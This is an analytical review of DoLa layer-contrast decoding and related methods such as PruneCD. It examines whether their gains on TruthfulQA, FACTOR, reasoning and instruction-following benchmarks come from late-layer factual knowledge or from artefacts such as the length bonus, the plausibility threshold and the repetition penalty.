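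DoLa's measured effect also differs between the two tests. For LLaMA-7B, the scores under ordinary decoding are close, but DoLa's MC1 is 2.4 points higher in the rerun and its MC2 is 7.3 points lower. Keeping the softmax would lower MC2, but it wouldn't explain the higher MC1. Results for newer models also vary between papers. *LayerCake* (2025) reports an MC1 of 34.2 for Llama-3-8B with DoLa, while *Listen to the Layers* reports 38.2. That difference is as large as the gain Sakai and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, so a DoLa score means little without a baseline from the same paper.

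Post-training also affects how much layer contrast helps. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds limited extra benefit from decoding-time methods, and *Quantized but Deceptive* reports a slight fall in MC1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Recall, reasoning and chat

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa improved results on FACTOR, which is closer to a test of recall, for all eight combinations of model and text source. The gains on news articles were 1.4 to 3.7 points. On Wikipedia, they were 3.6 points at 7B and 13B but only 0.8 at 33B and 0.2 at 65B. The Wikipedia set has 2,994 examples, so a gain of 3.6 points means over 100 more correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance.

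The rerun mostly matched the original results. DoLa raised accuracy in 16 of 20 combinations, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. One of those three was LLaMA-65B on Wikipedia, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.4%.

Four of the newer models (Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) gained 2.8 to 5.1 points on Wikipedia but less than one point on news. This could support the late-addition claim. Models have probably seen many of the Wikipedia facts in training, while a news story may depend on details they never learned, which subtraction can't bring out. But the original LLaMA models and Phi-2 gained on both.

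Gemma-2-2B accounted for the other two losses, with its accuracy falling from 67.7% to 46.5% on news and from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia. Yet the same model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA rose from 27.1 to 34.3. DoLa seems unlikely to be bringing out the model's factual knowledge in general, since it lowered accuracy so much on the test closer to plain recall.

Chuang and colleagues also tested DoLa on reasoning tasks, with the model writing out its steps before answering. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DoLa gained 4.0 points at 7B and 1.0 to 2.4 on the larger models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it lost 0.3 points at 7B and gained 1.3 to 2.8 on the larger models. Results on MPT-7B were similar to those at 7B, as DoLa gained 0.8 points on StrategyQA and lost 0.3 on GSM8K.

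These gains combine the effects of the subtraction and the repetition penalty that DoLa uses when generating text. The 2023 paper reports that the penalty helps DoLa and hurts ordinary decoding on both reasoning tests. But Chuang (2026) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, that both methods get worse on StrategyQA as the penalty increases. With differences of one to four points, the penalty setting could matter.

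In a test of 80 chat questions, GPT-4 preferred DoLa's answer 39 to 52 times, depending on the model, and the ordinary answer 25 to 38 times. Chuang and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate the same kind of answers for grammar and coherence, ignoring whether they were true. DoLa scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher out of 10 on three of the four models, and almost the same as ordinary decoding on the 65B model. So GPT-4 may have preferred DoLa's chat answers partly because they read better, rather than because they were more accurate.

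### Which layers produced the gains

In Chuang and colleagues' validation runs, the top range of comparison layers always did best on TruthfulQA, such as layers 16 to 31 for LLaMA-7B and 60 to 79 for LLaMA-65B. The bottom range always did best on FACTOR and GSM8K, with layers 0 to 15 for LLaMA-7B and 0 to 19 for the three larger models. They reused the bottom range for StrategyQA and the chat questions. MPT-7B followed the same pattern, with layers 24 to 31 on TruthfulQA and 2 to 7 on the others.

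The paper's explanation is that TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few factual words, for which the model's predictions still change in late layers. FACTOR's answers are whole sentences with many ordinary words, for which the predictions stop changing in early layers, so subtracting a lower layer works better there.

If that is right, the gains on FACTOR and the reasoning tests are weak evidence about late layers in particular. When subtracting a layer below 20 corrects an answer in LLaMA-65B, the correct answer became more probable somewhere in the 60 or more layers that follow, and that whole increase may have happened in the middle layers. Only the TruthfulQA gains come from comparison layers near the top, so that benchmark best isolates the late layers. But it is not the best test of recall, because it mostly measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, which a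 model might do without retrieving an extra fact.

The clearest evidence for late addition comes from a version of DoLa that subtracts the same layer at every token. For LLaMA-7B, layer 30 did best in validation, which leaves only two layers after it. MC1 rose from 25.6 to 34.5 and MC3 from 19.2 to 40.0, both better than standard DoLa. For LLaMA-13B, layer 38 of 40 did best, and MC1 rose from 28.3 to 33.0. Taken at face value, these results show that the last two layers alone moved many true answers up relative to false ones. In the larger models, MC1 fell below ordinary decoding, and the best layer differed between the two halves of the validation (50 and 38 at 33B, 36 and 72 at 65B).

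The original pattern, a late range on TruthfulQA and an early one on FACTOR, looks less general after the rerun, where only five of the ten models showed it: the four LLaMAs and Phi-2. Gemma-7B had the late range on both benchmarks, and Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B had the early range on both. Llama-3.1-8B reversed the pattern, with an early range on TruthfulQA and a late one on FACTOR. If answer length decided which layers work best, the pattern should hold across models, because the answers are the same.

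### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues' main purpose was to test other ways of choosing the comparison layer. Instead of the layers' predictions, their three rules look at each layer's attention, averaged over its heads (the parallel units that compute the attention weights). One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. The other two pick the layer whose attention is spread most widely or most narrowly, as measured by entropy:

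$$H(a) = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attention on token $i$. Everything after the choice of layer works as in DoLa.

On LLaMA-7B, the rule for narrow attention chose layers 22 to 30 on TruthfulQA, while DoLa mostly chose layer 16. MC2 rose from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8 and MC3 from 30.5 to 36.5, but MC1 fell from 34.6 to 33.4. Like the result for layer 30, this suggests that much of the useful change in LLaMA-7B happens near the top layer. Using one of the 32 attention heads to choose the layer raised MC3 further, to 38.4. Sakai and colleagues found that head by comparing heads on TruthfulQA, so some of its advantage may be luck. It was the best head in three of five random samples of 100 questions, but those samples also came from TruthfulQA.

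For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, it made almost no difference whether the subtracted layer came from the bottom or the top half of the network. DoLa took its comparison layer from layers 0 to 15, and the rule based on differences in attention took its layer from layers 16 to 31, but the two methods' scores were within 0.2 points of each other on MC1, MC2 and MC3.

One possible reason is that the early readouts were nearly flat at both depths, as Yu and colleagues found on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting a flat readout can't correct an error in the way the late-addition claim requires, but it can still change multiple-choice scores through the plausibility threshold and, without the softmax, through the bonus for longer answers. Sakai and colleagues say they followed Chuang and colleagues' procedure, which omits the softmax on this test. So the 4-point MC1 gains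 on these two models may have little to do with facts emerging in late layers.

### Whether late changes move towards the truth

Chuang and colleagues offer separate evidence for their explanation by measuring how far each layer's prediction is from the final layer's. In their example about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the distance at layer 26 of LLaMA-7B, in the units of their plot, is between 3 and 13 for the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and below 1 for "first Nigerian" and "Nobel Prize".

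The contrast is less clear at layer 30, where the word "was" has a distance of 6.5 and no piece of the name is above 2. The distance for "was" had fallen below 1 by layer 22 and then risen again. So LLaMA-7B's last two layers changed its prediction of an ordinary verb more than its prediction of the laureate's name, which means large late changes can't be specific to facts.

A count of the most distant layer for each token in CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news text with labelled names, is better evidence because it covers thousands of examples. Layer 0 was the most distant far less often for tokens in names than for other tokens. One of layers 22 to 30 was the most distant for 58% of tokens in names but only about 22% of other tokens. LLaMA-7B's predictions therefore seem to change in late layers more often for tokens in names.

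But the count doesn't measure whether these revisions were improvements. If layer 28 gave "Soyinka" a probability of 0.8 and another Nigerian writer 0.2, and the final layer reversed those figures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be the same as for the opposite change. Chuang and colleagues also didn't separate the names that the model predicted correctly from those it got wrong.

News text adds another difficulty because readers often can't guess the next name from the preceding text. If a sentence begins "The meeting was chaired by", the model's top prediction may change several times between layers without the model recalling any fact about the meeting. Late changes might then reflect uncertainty. Testing the late-addition claim would require tracking the correct name's margin over its main rival from layer to layer, on questions with known answers.

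According to Yu and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the probability of factual tokens tends to grow sharply through the layers. This is somewhat closer to a measure of accuracy than the distance between two predictions, because it tracks the factual tokens themselves. But wrong answers can gain probability too, and accuracy depends on whether the right or the wrong answer gains more.

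Chuang and colleagues have described the link between layers and factual knowledge in different ways. On their 2024 conference poster, they list as an observation that factual knowledge tends to be in the higher layers. In his thesis, Chuang writes that it "often emerges in higher layers", but in the conclusion he writes only that it emerges at different depths from linguistic patterns. Elsewhere in the thesis, he writes that DoLa "assumes" that facts and linguistic patterns are separated by layer. This last description fits the evidence best. The thesis repeats the 2023 experiments and adds no test of whether changes in the late layers favour the correct answer.

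## Control comparisons: how much of the gain depends on the layer subtracted

Besides subtracting an earlier layer, DoLa bars unlikely tokens, penalises repetition when it writes text and, on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, omits the softmax. Any of these other changes could raise a score even if late layers add no facts. Runs in the DoLa paper's appendices that change one part at a time suggest that most of the multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA doesn't depend on subtracting a late layer, although in the two smaller LLaMA models, subtracting a layer near the top does clearly better than the alternatives.

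### A comparison layer that has read one token

Chuang and colleagues tried the word embedding, layer 0, as the comparison layer at every token. Its readout depends only on the most recent token, so after "New" it is the same in a question about mayors as in a question about cheese. The readouts form a fixed table with one row for each possible last token and one column for each possible next token. At best, this table records which tokens tend to follow which, such as "York" after "New", so it can't contain the answer to a question or a misconception that the question tends to prompt.

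MPT-7B uses the same weights for its word embedding and its output head, so the table would contain even less for that model. The layer 0 readout mostly returns the token just read, so Chuang and colleagues left layer 0 out.

For LLaMA-7B, subtracting layer 0 gave an MC2 of 61.7, compared with 63.8 for full DoLa and 40.6 for ordinary scoring. Subtracting layer 0 therefore produced 91% of full DoLa's gain in this model, and 88 to 94% in the larger models. The table gives MC3 for each comparison, which is a better guide because it depends only on how the answers rank.

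| Model | Ordinary scoring | Layer 0 | Any even layer | One fixed layer | Full DoLa | Subtracting LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 19.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 32.1 | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 38.4 | 34.8 | 19.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.2 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 21.5 |

Layer 0 alone gives 84% of DoLa's MC3 gain at 7B and 67 to 73% in the larger models. To see how a layer that knows nothing about the question can help, write out the score it produces for an answer $a$:

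$$S(a) = \sum_j \ln q_N(a_j \mid \text{question},\, a_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_j \ln q_0(a_j \mid a_{j-1})$$

The second sum depends only on the answer's wording (for the first token, $a_{j-1}$ is the end of the prompt, which is the same for every question). The answer "Nothing happens" therefore gets the same adjustment under every question in the benchmark, and a researcher could calculate all the adjustments from the list of answers alone.

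One possible explanation is a context-insensitive prior, meaning that the model prefers some answers before using the specific content of the prompt. Ordinary scoring may favour false answers because they are familiar phrases, and subtracting the layer 0 readout would remove some of that advantage. The other possible explanation is answer length. Without the softmax, subtraction adds to the score for every token, which favours longer answers, and true answers may tend to be longer because they need qualifications. Running the layer 0 test with the softmax would help separate the two explanations, but Chuang and colleagues report the softmax comparison only for full DoLa.

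Another comparison in the same paper also suggests that the gain does not come from subtracting predictions based on less knowledge about the question. The last column of the table shows contrastive decoding, which subtracts LLaMA-7B's predictions from those of a larger LLaMA. LLaMA-7B processes the whole question and presumably shares many of the larger models' misconceptions, so subtracting its predictions should help if that explanation is right. MC3 changed by less than two points in either direction. Subtracting the word embedding, which contains no information about the question, added 7 to 9 points in the same three models.

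This doesn't rule out the late-addition claim. LLaMA-7B may be too similar to the larger models for its mistakes to stand out. On the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, subtracting it also raised the scores of LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B by 1.8 points each. But on TruthfulQA, the evidence fits a correction for wording or length better than a correction for missing facts.

Only the difference between layer 0 and the better columns can be credited to the late layers. Full DoLa beats layer 0 by 2.0 to 4.6 points of MC3. In LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, the fixed layer, which is two layers from the top, beats layer 0 by 9.9 and 8.2 points of MC3 and by 2.9 and 4.5 points of MC1. These large differences are the best evidence for late addition in DoLa's controls, and length can't easily account for them, since layer 0 should benefit from any length bonus too. In LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B, the fixed layer's lead in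 MC3 shrinks to 2.6 and 4.5 points, and its MC1 is below that of layer 0.

Even the large differences could partly come from bias, because an early readout can give too much probability to the same tokens on every prompt. One could test this by subtracting layer 30's average prediction over many unrelated questions instead of its prediction for the current question. If the average worked nearly as well, the gain would have little to do with what the last two layers add on a given question.

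### Changes in spread and changes in rank

MC2 can rise even when no answer changes its rank. Suppose a question's true answers score −10 and −14 and its false answers score −9 and −15. The true answers' share of the probability is

$$\frac{e^{-10}+e^{-14}}{e^{-9}+e^{-10}+e^{-14}+e^{-15}} \approx 0.27$$

Multiplying every score by 0.2 gives the true answers −2 and −2.8 and the false ones −1.8 and −3, and MC2 is about 0.48. A false answer still ranks first, so MC1 and MC3 stay at zero. As the multiplier approaches zero, MC2 approaches the share of the options that are true, which is one half here. A model that usually ranks a false answer first can therefore raise its MC2 just by shrinking the gaps between its scores, and LLaMA-7B started from an MC2 of only 40.6.

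Leaving out the softmax accounts for half of LLaMA-7B's gain on MC2 but less of its gain on MC3, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. When Chuang and colleagues put the softmax back, MC3 fell from 32.1 to 28.2, losing 30% of its gain. The softmax must therefore have reordered some answers as well as changing the spread of their scores.

Flattening can't explain all of DoLa's gains, however, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged and MC3 rose too.

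There is also some evidence that DoLa's scores aren't flat. On LLaMA-33B, Sakai and colleagues found that the best true answer led the best false one by 14.8 points on average, and that the true answers' scores had a standard deviation of 31.3. A lead of 14.8 points makes one answer over two million times as probable as the other. With gaps that large, MC2 comes close to counting the questions on which a true answer ranks first, instead of measuring degrees of confidence.

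Their variant that picks the layer with the widest attention had much less spread, with a standard deviation of 17.5, but almost the same MC2 (57.8, against 57.7 for DoLa). So spread doesn't seem to drive MC2 on this model. Sakai and colleagues don't give these figures for ordinary scoring, so their results don't show directly whether DoLa flattens or sharpens the scores.

MC2 may also be prone to calculation errors. In the same rerun, DoLa raised Gemma-2-2B's MC1 from 27.1 to 34.3 and its MC3 from 22.0 to 31.1, but its listed MC2 fell from 42.6 to 3.0. The new MC1 and MC2 scores are nearly impossible to reconcile, because whenever the best answer outscores all $k$ false ones, the true answers hold at least $1/(k+1)$ of the probability. An MC1 of 34.3 is compatible with an MC2 of 3.0 only if those questions typically had more than ten false answers each. A misprint or a numerical overflow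 seems more likely.

### Fixed and random layers

DoLa's rule for choosing a comparison layer at each token is meant to find the point after which the model adds its facts. If the gain comes from finding that point, a rule that ignores the model's predictions should do worse. Chuang and colleagues tested this on FACTOR by choosing layers at random.

| Model | News: ordinary | News: random | News: DoLa | Wikipedia: ordinary | Wikipedia: random | Wikipedia: DoLa |
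|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

The DoLa paper concludes that random layer selection is worse than ordinary decoding. That is true for the three larger models, whose scores fell by 1.5 to 7.8 points, but LLaMA-7B gained 1.0 to 1.7 points from random selection. For that model, roughly a quarter to a half of DoLa's gain on FACTOR does not depend on a selection rule.

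The losses in the larger models show that the choice of layer matters on FACTOR. Choosing the layer at random leaves the rest of DoLa unchanged, so the rest of DoLa doesn't guarantee a gain. But random choice can do harm either by picking unsuitable layers or by switching layers within a sentence, so that the score adds up readouts with very different biases.

On FACTOR, subtracting a fixed layer near the bottom of the network seems to be enough, without DoLa's token-by-token switching. Fixed layers chosen by validation, all between 2 and 10, beat DoLa in seven of the eight combinations of model and text source. For example, LLaMA-65B reached 67.5% on news with a fixed layer and 66.2% with DoLa. The exception was LLaMA-13B on Wikipedia, where DoLa was ahead by 0.4 points.

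DoLa's rule did slightly better than the fixed layer on reasoning tests. It scored higher on StrategyQA in all four models, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and on GSM8K in three of four. The best fixed layer also varied with the sample. It was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered the score. This is a good practical reason to prefer DoLa's rule when there is little validation data, but it isn't evidence that the rule finds where facts appear.

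On TruthfulQA, the effect of layer choice depends on the model. Sakai and colleagues compared DoLa's rule for choosing the layer with three of their own based on attention. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all four rules gave scores within 0.2 points of each other. But on Phi-2, MC1 ranged from 29.3 to 35.0 and MC3 from 28.2 to 34.8. Gemma-2-2B's MC1 ranged from 28.3 to 34.3, and LLaMA-7B's MC3 from 28.8 to 36.5.

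Flat readouts could explain the matching gains on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, because subtracting them adds only the length bonus, which is the same at every depth. An easy check is to add ln V, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, to Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary score for each answer token, without subtracting an early layer. If MC1 rises from 31.6 to about 35.6, the length bonus explains the whole gain.

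### Whether the threshold does the work

The plausibility threshold could also raise multiple-choice scores by itself. None of DoLa's published controls applies the threshold without the subtraction, so its effect has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

The DoLa paper gives a threshold α of 0.1, with a 1000-point penalty for tokens that fail it. But the commands Chuang published with the code don't set a threshold for TruthfulQA or FACTOR, so whether one applies depends on the default in the evaluation scripts.

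With α at 0.1, answers would rank first by how few of their tokens fail the threshold, and the comparison layer would affect only the order of answers with the same number of failures. On TruthfulQA, this would mostly reward short, predictable answers.

The scores from the rerun don't fit that account. If one of three true answers contained a single penalised token and the others contained none, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 471. The average standard deviation on LLaMA-33B is 31.3, so this could happen on at most about one question in fifteen. But people wrote these answers, and human text usually contains a few words that the model considers much less likely than its first choice, so a threshold of 0.1 should penalise tokens in most questions.

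The rerun most likely had the threshold switched off on TruthfulQA, or set far below 0.1. Sakai and colleagues followed Chuang and colleagues' evaluation protocol, so the same may be true of the original scores. Running the test this way would be reasonable, because without the softmax each token's score is independent of the rest of the vocabulary, and the threshold isn't needed to keep an implausible token from taking probability away from the answer.

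On FACTOR, the threshold is harder to rule out as the source of the gain. Chuang and colleagues keep the softmax there, which cancels the length bonus, so a flat comparison layer could change the ranking only through the threshold. On the Wikipedia set, Sakai and colleagues' four rules again give similar scores, at 64.4 to 64.6% for Mistral-7B and 67.1 to 67.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 60.6% and 63.9% for ordinary scoring. Either these models' readouts aren't as flat as they appear, or the threshold produced gains of more than three points that didn't depend on any particular layer. Testing ordinary scoring with the threshold added would settle this and take little compute.

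When a model writes text, the threshold's effect depends on how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which always passes the threshold, so the threshold alone can't change the output. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the written TruthfulQA answers and both reasoning tests, so the threshold can't explain those gains. In the chat test, however, they drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier ones, so the threshold does matter there. If tokens below it hold 3% of the probability at each step, ordinary sampling picks about three of them in every hundred tokens, while DoLa picks none. The absence of these unlikely tokens could partly explain why GPT-4 preferred DoLa's chat answers.

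### Flat readouts and the repetition penalty

Yu and colleagues measured how flat DoLa's early readouts are by calculating the entropy of the predicted token probabilities, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,000 prompts from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln V$, when all $V$ tokens are equally likely. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is 11.76. The early readouts averaged 11.75, which is equivalent to a guess among about 127,000 equally likely tokens. The full model averaged 1.37, equivalent to a guess among about four.

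The early readouts didn't rank the right tokens highly either. On average, only 0.43 of an early readout's top 25 tokens were among the full model's top 25. In the example Yu and colleagues plot, the two lists shared no tokens, and the readout's top scores were all below 0.3.

These figures are from one model and may partly reflect the software, since the library version of DoLa doesn't normalise a state before computing token scores from it. Intermediate states in Llama models are small compared with the normalised final state, so they produce small scores, which the softmax turns into a nearly uniform distribution. Normalising the same layer's state first might give a much sharper distribution. The measurement is therefore strong evidence about DoLa as people commonly run it on newer models, but weaker evidence about what the middle layers contain.

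Subtracting a comparison layer with a flat readout can't change which token greedy decoding picks. Yet DoLa considerably changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's written answers to TruthfulQA. The share that a judge rated informative rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, while the share rated true fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. If the readouts were as flat on these prompts as on TriviaQA, something other than the subtraction caused the change.

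The repetition penalty is the most likely explanation. At the usual setting of 1.2, it divides a token's score by 1.2 if the token has already appeared and its score is positive. DoLa applies the penalty after the subtraction, and with a flat comparison layer the score of a token with final probability $p$ is about $\ln p + 11.76$. A repeated token with a probability of 0.80 has a score of 11.54 before the penalty and 9.61 after it. A new token with a probability of 0.12 scores 9.64, so it ranks above the repeated token.

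The repetition penalty could matter a great deal on TruthfulQA, because the usual implementation also counts tokens in the prompt as repeats. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, so the penalty makes every word of that reply less likely. The model would then refuse less often, and some of its additional answers would be false. Yu and colleagues' results show this pattern, as do those for LLaMA-33B in the original experiments.

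In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-33B refused to answer 62.7% of questions under contrastive decoding, compared with 38.1% under ordinary decoding. This is a serious objection to the idea that the repetition penalty suppresses refusals by itself. They give a single penalty setting for all their experiments, and if it also applied to contrastive decoding, it can't have been strong enough to do so. They varied the penalty only on StrategyQA and GSM8K. Running ordinary decoding with the penalty on TruthfulQA would show how much it contributes.

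None of this affects the multiple-choice results, which involve no repetition penalty.

### Subtracting a model with missing layers

Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, avoids flat readouts by running the same model a second time with a few layers skipped partway up, and subtracting that prediction. The final layers, normalisation and output head still run. When Yu and colleagues skipped eight layers after the point where DoLa would have stopped, the resulting predictions had an average entropy of 2.27 and shared, on average, 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's.

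To decide which layers to skip, they first find the half of the network whose removal least harms prediction of ordinary web text. They then remove each layer in that half in turn and measure MC1 on TruthfulQA validation questions. They skip the layers whose removal lowers MC1 most, between one and eight depending on the model. They aim to make the second prediction fluent but less truthful, so that subtracting it isolates the effect of knowledge.

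The table gives results for ordinary decoding, DoLa and PruneCD, in that order.

| Model | MC1 | MC3 | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 / 38.7 / 42.8 | 30.2 / 27.7 / 31.7 | 67.0 / 67.3 / 67.5 | 75.4 / 73.4 / 76.6 | 77.2 / 78.2 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.0 / 33.2 / 36.1 | 25.1 / 24.0 / 28.0 | 52.3 / 52.3 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 68.5 / 69.9 | 66.0 / 66.4 / 70.6 |
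| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8 / 27.3 / 27.6 | 21.6 / 21.2 / 22.5 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 34.2 | 59.2 / 60.4 / 61.7 | 35.9 / 36.4 / 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.1 / 44.3 / 48.1 | 36.0 / 32.0 / 35.7 | 65.6 / 65.5 / 66.6 | 73.7 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 51.6 / 50.5 / 54.1 |

PruneCD scores higher than DoLa in every cell, and higher than ordinary decoding in all but one (Mistral's MC3). These scores support Yu and colleagues' view that an informative comparison works better than a flat one. They also fit the repair condition, which a flat comparison can't meet.

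Recall of facts improved least, though. On TriviaQA, which tests knowledge almost purely, PruneCD gained 0.5 to 1.1 points over ordinary decoding, or roughly 55 to 125 of 11,313 questions. On GSM8K, where the difficulty is mostly arithmetic, it gained 2.6 to 4.6 points. If the skipped layers mainly stored facts, TriviaQA should have gained more than GSM8K. Skipping layers seems to make the model worse in general, and subtracting such a model helps with several kinds of error.

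PruneCD's most striking result should be given less weight because the scoring can give full marks to a response that doesn't answer the question. On written TruthfulQA answers, PruneCD's combined score for truth and informativeness was 79.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 37.3 for ordinary decoding and 52.6 for DoLa. Yu and colleagues explain that PruneCD often produces "I have no comment" followed by a short reason for the uncertainty. The judge counts the refusal as true and the reason as informative.

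The position of the skipped layers matters more to the late-addition claim than the scores do. Yu and colleagues illustrate a configuration for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that skips layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32. Both predictions pass through every layer after that, so whatever the late layers add regardless of the earlier state cancels in the subtraction. The cancellation is incomplete because the late layers respond differently to an altered state. Still, a contrast that keeps the whole upper half of the network on both sides raised MC1 by four points on this model, while DoLa, which removes the late layers from one side, raised it by 0.1.

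## Small models, post-trained models and confident errors: where layer contrast fails

DoLa's clearest gains are on the first LLaMA models. It scores worse than guessing on GPT-2, mostly lowers scores on T5, and barely changes answers that a post-trained model gives with near certainty. These failures have different causes, only some of which involve late layers.

### GPT-2 scores below chance

Chuang and colleagues tried DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, MC1 fell from 23.5 to 22.9, a difference of about five questions, and MC3 fell from 20.0 to 16.4. Accuracy fell much further on FACTOR, from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia. Both final scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

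They conjecture that small models don't learn enough facts for their layers to differ much, so contrasting the layers can't help. This could explain the lack of a gain, but not a loss this large. If the earlier readout were flat, subtracting it would barely change the ranking. If it were nearly identical to the final one, the difference would be mostly noise, and accuracy would fall towards 25%. On Wikipedia, DoLa got about 626 of 2,994 questions right, over 120 fewer than expected from guessing. That is a gap of about five standard deviations, so something in the scoring favoured the false continuations.

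DoLa must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-2 Medium got about 425 news questions right under ordinary scoring and 230 under DoLa, so it lost at least 195 correct answers. On Wikipedia the minimum loss is about 320 out of 946.

It is hard to believe that the subtraction alone turned GPT-2's correct answers into wrong ones. The true continuation's lead would have to be larger at the comparison layer than at the final layer, and pushing accuracy below chance would take an earlier readout that systematically favours true continuations more than the complete model does. GPT-2's later layers would then be moving predictions away from the truth, which contradicts the late-addition claim. This wouldn't be overwriting either, because the final layer still had these answers right.

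Two features of the set-up are more likely causes. One is the plausibility threshold, if it was on. A small model will assign many words in an encyclopedia sentence probabilities too low to pass the threshold, and the penalty for each outweighs ordinary differences in score. The continuation with the smallest share of such words then scores highest, almost regardless of what any earlier layer predicted. This would tend to favor the false variants, because InstructGPT wrote them, and text from a language model tends to contain fewer surprising words than the human-written true sentences.

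The other is the word embedding. GPT-2 shares its weights between the embedding and the output head, as MPT-7B does, but Chuang and colleagues don't say whether they also excluded layer 0 for GPT-2. If they didn't, DoLa may often have subtracted a prediction that mostly repeated the last input token. Scoring GPT-2 with the threshold alone, and then with layer 0 excluded, would show which of these matters.

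Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain Gemma-2-2B's 21-point loss on FACTOR's news questions, since its accuracy before DoLa was higher than LLaMA-65B's.

An older method offers some evidence that layer contrast can harm small models. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) proposed autocontrastive decoding, which uses a lower layer's predictions to mark candidates the model should avoid. Their example contrasts GPT-2's top layer, layer 24, with layer 12. They report that the method makes generated text much better and less prone to degenerate. According to Chuang and colleagues, Gera and colleagues also acknowledge that it increases hallucination.

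Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to model size. Unlike DoLa, autocontrastive decoding also uses prediction heads trained for the lower layers, so its errors are less likely to come from a badly fitted output head. A simpler possibility is that the contrast favors specific, varied wording. That would improve fluency in any model, but if the model had learned few facts, many of the added details would be wrong.

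### T5 and the assumption of gradual change

*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (Sun, Yong and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on FLAN-T5, which is less likely to meet the assumption that states change gradually from layer to layer. FLAN-T5 has two stacks of layers. An encoder reads the whole prompt, and a decoder writes the answer, using the encoder's output at every layer.

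They also changed the formula. With $\ell_N$ for the final layer's logits, $\ell_M$ for the comparison layer's and $\lambda$ for the strength of the contrast, the new scores are

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_N + \lambda(\ell_N - \ell_M)$$

This keeps the final prediction and adds the contrast to it, so a repair is harder than in standard DoLa. The contrast margin is $(1+\lambda)m_N - \lambda m_M$, and for an error it is positive only if

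$$m_M < \left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) m_N$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the wrong answer's lead at the comparison layer must be more than twice its lead at the final layer.

The main test was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as ending with a given phrase.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Small | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 26.4% | 23.0% |
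| FLAN-T5-Large | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 28.8% | 25.3% |

Only the smallest model improved. This is the opposite of what Chuang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 would suggest, although following instructions is a different skill from recalling facts.

Some of the losses may also come from the scoring. One task was to write a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Ordinary decoding on FLAN-T5-XL produced only that sentence, which passed the check. DoLa produced a short passage about the environment that failed because it lacked the ending, but GPT-4 rated it higher for quality and instruction-following (7.5 against 5.5).

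Sun and colleagues attribute the mixed results to unstable readouts from early layers. In one prompt, the model had to use the word "lacking". The word's rank among possible next tokens in FLAN-T5-Large was 192 at layer 2, 5,585 at layer 8, 108 at layer 20, 180 at layer 22 and 5 at the final layer. DoLa ranked it first because it had gained more in the last layers than the other candidates. The resulting sentence described throughput and fault tolerance as "lacking", which followed the instruction but made little sense. IFEval doesn't check whether the output is true, so these results can't support either claim about facts.

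Another experiment by Sun and colleagues bears on how to interpret changes in late layers. In MemoTrap, a model must finish a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, so the instruction conflicts with a memorised phrase. Sun and colleagues used 100 examples to find a direction in the model's state that favours following the instruction, then added it at a single decoder layer during generation. Adding it at layer 10 of 24 raised FLAN-T5-Large's accuracy on 300 other examples from 52.0% to 99.7%. Adding it near the top had much less effect, even though the readouts there were still changing.

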